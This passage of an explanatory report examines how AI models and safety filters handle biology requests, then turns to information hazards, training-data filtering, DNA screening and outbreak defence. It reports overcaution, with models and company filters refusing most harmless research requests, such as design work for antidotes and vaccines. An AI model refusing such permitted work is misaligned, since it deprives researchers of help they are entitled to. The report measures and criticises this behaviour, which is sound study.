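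The table shows the range across the models in each benchmark. The under-refusal rate is whatever remains after subtracting the last column from 100%.

| Benchmark | Models or set-ups tested | Ordinary requests refused | High-risk requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER | 52 | 0% to 24% | 6% to 96% |
| RefusalBench | 19 | 0% to 92% | 0% to 100% |
| BioSecBench-Refusal | 16 | 7% to 74% | 1% to 62% |

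Weidener and colleagues found that, overall, models refused 20.0% of requests about harmless human proteins and 41.8% of those about the most tightly regulated targets. Over-refusal was much rarer in BioTIER, where most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions and the strictest ones mainly refused those close to the boundary.

Claude Opus 4.7 refused about 21% of the harmless questions in the BioTIER benchmark but 77% of the harmless requests in the RefusalBench benchmark. BioTIER's harmless questions tend to be short and conceptual, whereas RefusalBench's ask for detailed design work. An over-refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of what the model refused.

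A high refusal rate also does not show that a model is good at recognising danger. Weidener and colleagues subtract the refusal rate for harmless requests from the rate for high-risk ones, a measure called Youden's J. A model that refuses everything scores 0, and one that refuses every high-risk request and no harmless ones scores 1. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, refused 95.3% of high-risk requests but also 91.5% of harmless ones, so it scored only 0.04. xAI's Grok 4.20 refused 81.7% of high-risk requests and 3.0% of harmless ones, for a score of 0.79.

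If 100,000 ordinary users and 10 malicious ones (invented numbers) each made one request, and the same rates applied, Kimi would refuse 91,500 of the ordinary users and nine or ten of the malicious ones. Grok would refuse 3,000 ordinary users and about eight malicious ones.

The same measure shows that stricter safeguards can be worse at separating high-risk requests from harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.5 refused every high-risk request in RefusalBench and 33% of the harmless ones. Opus 4.7 could not improve on the first result, but it refused 77% of the harmless requests. However, the score assumes that models should refuse the high-risk requests, even though these had a legitimate research purpose. For example, someone designing a protein that binds to a toxin may be working on an antidote. The benchmark also has a separate set of 15 requests that any careful model should refuse. Eight models,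 including Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20, refused these at least 95% of the time, while three almost never did.

Wintermute and colleagues found that nearly every set-up refused routine research more often than tasks with a hidden hazard. Most refusals came from the company's filters before the model began work. GPT-5.5's filters, for example, blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model itself declined only another 4%. The researchers suspect that the filters react to alarming words, which are common in papers about vaccines and antivenoms. Models that received a request sometimes recognised dangers the filters had missed, but too few requests got past the filters to show how reliably they do so.

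These rates can also change quickly. Marshall and colleagues retested four models within weeks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate for high-risk questions had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, with almost no increase in over-refusal. Two other models' refusal rates had fallen by 12 and 15 percentage points. A company can therefore improve its safeguards without inconveniencing many more researchers, but a published score may soon be out of date.

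### What a refusal rate cannot show

None of these benchmarks measures uplift. BioTIER counts any substantive answer to a high-risk question as a failure, whether or not the answer is accurate, usable or easy to find elsewhere. Marshall and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on how much information a person could get from a model, not as a measure of how much that information would help.

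The least strict model in the benchmark answered 95% of the high-risk questions. How far this undermines a stricter competitor's refusals depends on how good those answers are, which the benchmark does not measure.

Refusal rates can also give credit to the wrong safeguard. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, examined systems in which a developer adds a filter to another company's model. (Here "uplift" means a change in benchmark scores, not in what people can do.) Mahato split each system's ability to tell requests apart into two parts:

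total difference = difference due to the model provider + difference due to the added filter

Two of six systems passed the study's main test, and both used Claude Opus 4.5. The provider's own refusals accounted for a difference of 55.3 percentage points between the share of high-risk requests blocked or altered and the lower share of matched harmless ones. One added filter contributed nothing to this difference, and the other reduced it by 4.3 points. Anyone who looked only at the final refusals would have thought both filters worked.

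Mahato then tested the two systems on 104 new pairs of requests. They blocked or altered about 90% of the high-risk requests, but also 30% and 40% of the harmless ones, well above the study's 20% limit. The provider alone had refused 30% of the harmless requests, and an added filter can't restore an answer the provider has already refused.

Some safeguards add a warning or remove part of an answer instead of refusing, which could in principle give researchers the public facts without the extra guidance. Mahato tested whether AI models could reliably check what remained in such answers, and none met the study's standards. Mahato therefore does not claim that the safeguards removed dangerous content or reduced the risk of an attack.

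## Restricting publication, data or materials instead of models

Refusals and filters change only what a model contributes. If public sources alone already let people do serious harm, governments and scientists have to use other measures. They can limit what scientists publish, what data developers train on and what materials people can buy, or prepare the country for an outbreak.

### How true information can do harm

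The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the problem. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a capable person can work out. Sometimes it is enough to know that something can be done, which the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment knew and the wartime scientists did not.

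An attention hazard can arise even when all the information is already public. An attacker has to search through many possible ways to do harm for a promising one, and a warning about the most dangerous shortens that search. Bostrom therefore thinks it is a mistake to assume that further discussion of a published idea can do no more damage. The same objection applies to a company that defends a chatbot's answer only by saying that the facts were public.

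*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) applies Bostrom's idea to biology and gives two historical examples of warnings that backfired. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan concluded that those countries thought the weapons were useful, and began developing its own. Decades later, American worries about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological programme. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) describes a more recent case, in which news coverage of a published laboratory method spread the hazard by explaining the method's implications.

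Staying silent has a drawback too, since legislators won't fund defences against a danger nobody has described to them. People who warn of a risk can make the warning less hazardous by describing the risk in general terms, but they can't remove the hazard entirely.

### The bird flu papers

In September 2011, Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a scientific conference about experiments that had made a bird flu virus more contagious. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had done different experiments that pointed to a similar conclusion. The US government had funded the work. Fouchier's team submitted its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*.

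The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, reviewed both papers and in December 2011 recommended against publishing them in full, but it had no power to stop the journals from doing so. Critics feared that the details would make it much easier for someone to create a dangerous strain, and some thought the scientists should never have done the experiments. Supporters replied that health agencies needed the results to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Of the 860 people with confirmed infections from wild viruses between 2003 and early 2018, 454 died.

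Influenza researchers paused such experiments in January 2012 while governments, WHO and scientific societies discussed what to do. In March, the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and changed its advice. It backed publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The Dutch government required an export licence for Fouchier's manuscript, which it then granted. The journals had published both papers in full by the end of June.

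Researchers later resumed most of the work, and the US government began to vet similar proposals before funding them. Lewis and colleagues consider the argument over publication largely unresolved. They suggest treating nature as one of the "bad actors", because keeping results from people who would misuse them also hides information that health agencies need to monitor the natural virus.

The board also gave its advice only after the experiments were finished, the papers were with the journals and Fouchier had described the work in public. Vetting proposals before funding them allows the decision to be made before there are any results to leak.

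### The withheld toxin sequence

In 2013, scientists who believed they had identified a new type of botulinum toxin asked the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* for permission to publish without depositing the toxin's genetic sequence in a public database. The journal agreed because no existing antitoxin could neutralise the toxin.

The decision kept the sequence from possible attackers, but also from most of the laboratories that could have developed a treatment or checked the claim. This made it harder to discover that the danger was smaller than it first seemed. In 2016, other laboratories that had eventually received samples reported that an existing antitoxin worked against the toxin, and they disagreed with the original team about how unusual it was.

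Lewis and colleagues think at least limited disclosure was probably the better choice in this case. In their view, the worst plausible outcome was a new weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe, and an attacker would have needed considerable skill to turn the sequence into a weapon. According to a commentary published with the later results, scientists also have a duty to let others counter a threat, and holding back competitors for personal or commercial reasons is unethical. The team could have chosen an option between a public database and near-total secrecy, such as giving the sequence to a few vetted laboratories at the start.

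### Why secrecy has to come early

A decision to withhold information before release covers every copy, because only a handful of people hold it. After release, copies are on thousands of computers, in web archives and in the text developers use to train models, so removing the original keeps the information only from people who have no copy and can't find one.

A late attempt at secrecy can even increase the danger. Bostrom notes that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues add that attackers learn from a public row over a paper which approaches experts fear most, and that such a row rewards scientists who want notoriety or citations.

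Even early secrecy may only delay the spread of a discovery, because someone else can make it too. How much that matters depends on who the likely attackers are. If they are a few sophisticated groups, they probably already know any easily discovered fact, or soon will, so publishing it mainly helps defenders. If they are numerous and unskilled, discovering the same fact may be an obstacle that many of them would never get past alone.

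Leaving part of the method out of a published paper may protect less than it used to, because AI makes rediscovery easier. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents could rebuild some biological software tools from limited descriptions, though they had little success with a highly complex one.

Lewis and colleagues suggest judging a new finding by how much it adds to what is already widely available, which is the marginal-risk test applied to a paper instead of a model. If an attack would require several missing pieces of knowledge, the piece that is hardest to discover is the most dangerous to publish. A piece also becomes more dangerous as the techniques needed to use it get cheaper. When the hazard is uncertain, they favour caution because they think underestimating it would be worse than overestimating it. The toxin case shows that caution can also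 do harm by shutting out the people who could have resolved the uncertainty.

The best time to ask these questions is before the experiment, but scientists have little incentive to do so. Funders increasingly require them to share data, and universities seldom give tenure for unpublished work. Since 1985, US policy has also favoured openness, leaving fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and Germany's constitution protects freedom of research. Governments can classify findings or control their export, but critics consider both poorly suited to biology.

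### Leaving texts out of a model's training

A developer can keep a paper out of a model's training text, even though it can't remove the paper from public access. The best-known test of this is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by a team from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. The team trained several language models of the same design from scratch, some on all the text and others on filtered text.

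The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of warning words. More than 90% of documents passed without further review. In one version, a small AI model then read the flagged documents and selected which to remove, which took less than 1% of the computing used in training. A stricter version removed every flagged document. To avoid working with dangerous material, the researchers used multiple-choice questions to measure knowledge of related but harmless biology as a proxy.

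The filtered models did much worse than the others on this biology and equally well on unrelated subjects. Up to 10,000 rounds of further training on related text did not restore the missing knowledge. Earlier methods, which train a model normally and then suppress what it has learned, failed after less than a tenth as much training. This durability matters most for open-weight models, which developers can't monitor or recall.

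O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for scientific knowledge because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents. Other researchers had less success making models safer by filtering out toxic language, perhaps because a tendency to be offensive doesn't depend on particular facts.

However, a filtered model can still explain and combine information it was not trained on if someone supplies it, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore gives less protection when the public sources are more dangerous, because a user or a search tool could supply them. O'Brien and colleagues recommend using filtering alongside other safeguards, and suggest that a company could connect its model to sensitive databases only for trusted users.

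The experiment also used models with only 6.9 billion weights, far fewer than leading models have, and they had not been trained to hold a conversation. A larger model might infer some of the missing information from hints in the remaining text, as the models in *Connecting the Dots* did when they identified the unnamed city. The stricter filter removed more than 8% of the training documents, many of which must have been harmless, and a model that knows little virology is less useful to virologists.

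The result may not extend to models trained on biological data instead of text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) found that filtering was moderately effective for such models but not durable against someone with access to the relevant data.

### Tiered access to new data

The main argument for controlling the data itself is that one developer may leave sensitive data out of a model, but anyone else can still use it if it is on the open web. Some developers already exclude data about viruses voluntarily. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that these developers have to guess what to exclude because no expert-backed guidance exists.

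The most detailed proposal is *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, including Pannu, 2026). It sorts biological data into five levels, from 0 to 4, according to how much the data would probably help a model learn dangerous abilities. Nearly all data would be at level 0, with no restrictions. Above that, researchers would first have to identify themselves and accept monitoring, and then get approval for each use.

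At the highest levels, the data would stay on a secure computer system. Researchers would send their programs to it, and only checked results could leave. Health researchers in Britain and the United States already analyse patient records this way, though not to train large AI models.

The rules would cover only new data, since nobody can withdraw what is already public. They would also cover privately funded laboratories, which many current US rules do not. An independent board of experts in AI, biology, security, law and ethics would write the rules. Bloomfield and colleagues don't want the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to be in charge, because it is the largest funder of the research it would be judging. They also want firm deadlines and a right of appeal. Under NIH's existing rules for human genetic data, scientists can wait months for access and have almost no way to challenge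 a refusal.

The plan assumes that a model learns dangerous abilities mainly from data closely related to them. Models trained without virus data did worse on tasks about viruses, which is some evidence for this assumption. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the levels will need revising if models can learn the same things from large amounts of ordinary data. Jaime Yassif of NTI, a non-profit security organisation, also favours tiers but says nobody yet knows whether the controls can cover only data on human pathogens or must extend much further.

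Outbreaks would be the hardest test of data restrictions. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a writer at the University of Virginia, examines how that would have worked in January 2020. Vaccine developers were using openly shared data to choose designs before WHO declared a pandemic in March. An expert panel would have had to decide whether to lift the rules while nobody knew how far the virus would spread. The writer admires the proposal but thinks the exception must take effect without a committee having to deliberate.

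Secure systems powerful enough to train AI models are expensive, so small laboratories would need public funding to use them. The controls would also lose much of their effect if a single country published the same data. But they would let developers release open-weight models with less worry, because the data needed to make the models dangerous would be harder to get.

NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) makes a related proposal, which would apply access tiers to specialised AI tools instead of data, with stricter checks on users of the riskier tools. Such a system also records how people use the tools, which a public download does not.

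### Checking orders for DNA

Biologists often buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Under a screening system, the company compares each order with known sequences of concern and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering anything it flags. The screening is the same whether the customer learned what to order from a textbook, a colleague or a chatbot.

*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a report from the think tank Institute for Progress, calls synthetic DNA the point where controls currently have the most leverage. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen depends on synthetic DNA, and only a few companies make the more complex products. The report estimates that about 80% of commercial providers would have to screen their orders to reduce the risk meaningfully.

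The US government issued voluntary guidance on gene synthesis screening in 2010. A 2024 framework required federally funded organisations to buy from companies that screen, and an executive order in May 2025 called for ways to enforce this, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Union's proposed Biotech Act includes screening, Big Think reports. The Belfer Center recommends that the United States require screening for private buyers too, and make companies report customers who fail the checks.

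Screening hinders science less than secrecy does, because researchers can still read and publish everything, though they face delays, paperwork and perhaps higher prices. Companies worry about revealing customers' confidential projects. Esvelt proposed encrypting orders so that a shared system could check them without revealing their contents. Screening will probably be less effective against state programmes, which can use front organisations or make their own materials.

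### Preparing for an outbreak

Public health defence is based on the assumption that some attempts will succeed. Disease surveillance can detect an outbreak sooner, and tests, vaccines and treatments can limit the number of deaths. These measures lower H, the harm per successful attack, in the formula for expected harm. They may also lower N, the number of people who try, because an attacker who expects to achieve little and to be identified has less reason to begin. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) builds a national strategy on this idea, with chapters on detecting an outbreak, tracing its source and recovering from it.

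AI can also help defend against biological threats. In July 2026, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* made AI the sixteenth technology priority in its plan for protecting the United States from these threats. It calls for investment in AI-enabled surveillance, faster development of vaccines and treatments, and better ways to trace an attack to its source.

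Defence also works against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, so it would be worth paying for even if nobody ever attempted an attack. But it is expensive, takes years to build and can't save the first victims. It also relies on scientists sharing data about new pathogens quickly, so tight controls on data could weaken it.

### What each measure lowers

| Where to act | Effect on the baseline | Effect on the model's marginal risk | Main cost to science |
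|---|---|---|---|
| Publication and new data | Keeps it from rising, but does not lower it | Lowers it if models would have learned from the material | Slower checking, treatment and surveillance |
| Models | None, unless the model is itself part of the baseline | Lowers it | Refused requests and less help with virology |
| Materials | Lowers it | Lowers it | Delays and checks on customers |
| Public health defence | Lowers it | Lowers it | Little, apart from competition for money |

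Suppose that the expected harm per year, in arbitrary units, is 2 with public sources alone (the baseline) and 10 with a model as well, so the model's marginal risk is 8. If DNA screening stopped half of all attacks, the two figures would fall to 1 and 5, and the marginal risk to 4. Safeguards alone, if they removed three quarters of the model's contribution, would cut the marginal risk to 2 but leave the baseline at 2. Using both measures would reduce the baseline and the marginal risk to 1 each.

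Withholding a paper can raise a model's marginal risk without making anyone less safe. Suppose that publishing a finding would raise the baseline from 2 to 5, but that a model can work out the finding for itself, so the harm with the model is 10 either way. The model's marginal risk is 5 if the journal publishes the paper and 8 if it withholds it. Withholding the paper protects against people who don't use the model and makes no difference to the risk from those who do, yet an assessor would find that the model had become more dangerous.

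### Matching the measures to the situation

The best combination depends on how dangerous public sources already are and how much AI adds to them.

| | Low AI uplift | High AI uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Low public baseline | Keep most research open, review the riskiest projects before they start, and keep testing new models | Put safeguards on models, filter training text and control the most sensitive new data, because most of the danger would come through the model |
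| High public baseline | Screen DNA orders and strengthen public health, because limiting models would leave most of the danger in place | Screen orders and strengthen public health first, then add safeguards to models, because each source makes the other more useful |

When the baseline and AI uplift are both low, heavy restrictions would do more harm than good. But reviewing a few projects early takes little effort, and it is the only chance to keep a dangerous finding from becoming public. When the baseline is low and AI uplift is high, limits on models do the most good, because an attacker who is refused has no other source nearly as useful. Filtering also works best in this case, because there is less dangerous material that an attacker could supply to a filtered model.

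If many attacks would happen without AI, even a small proportional increase from AI models can add many more, so cheap safeguards on models may still be worthwhile. But an equally small improvement in screening would prevent as many attacks and would also work against people who never use AI.

A country can be in several cells at once, because novices start from a low baseline and state programmes from a high one. DNA screening works better against novices and small groups than against states, whereas vaccines and surveillance help against any attacker.

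A country can also move from one cell to another without any change in what scientists publish. If a developer releases the weights of a very helpful model that lacks durable safeguards, the high AI uplift becomes a high public baseline for every later model. Screening and public health defence would still work, but both take years to put in place, so a government that waits for such a release before starting won't have them in time.
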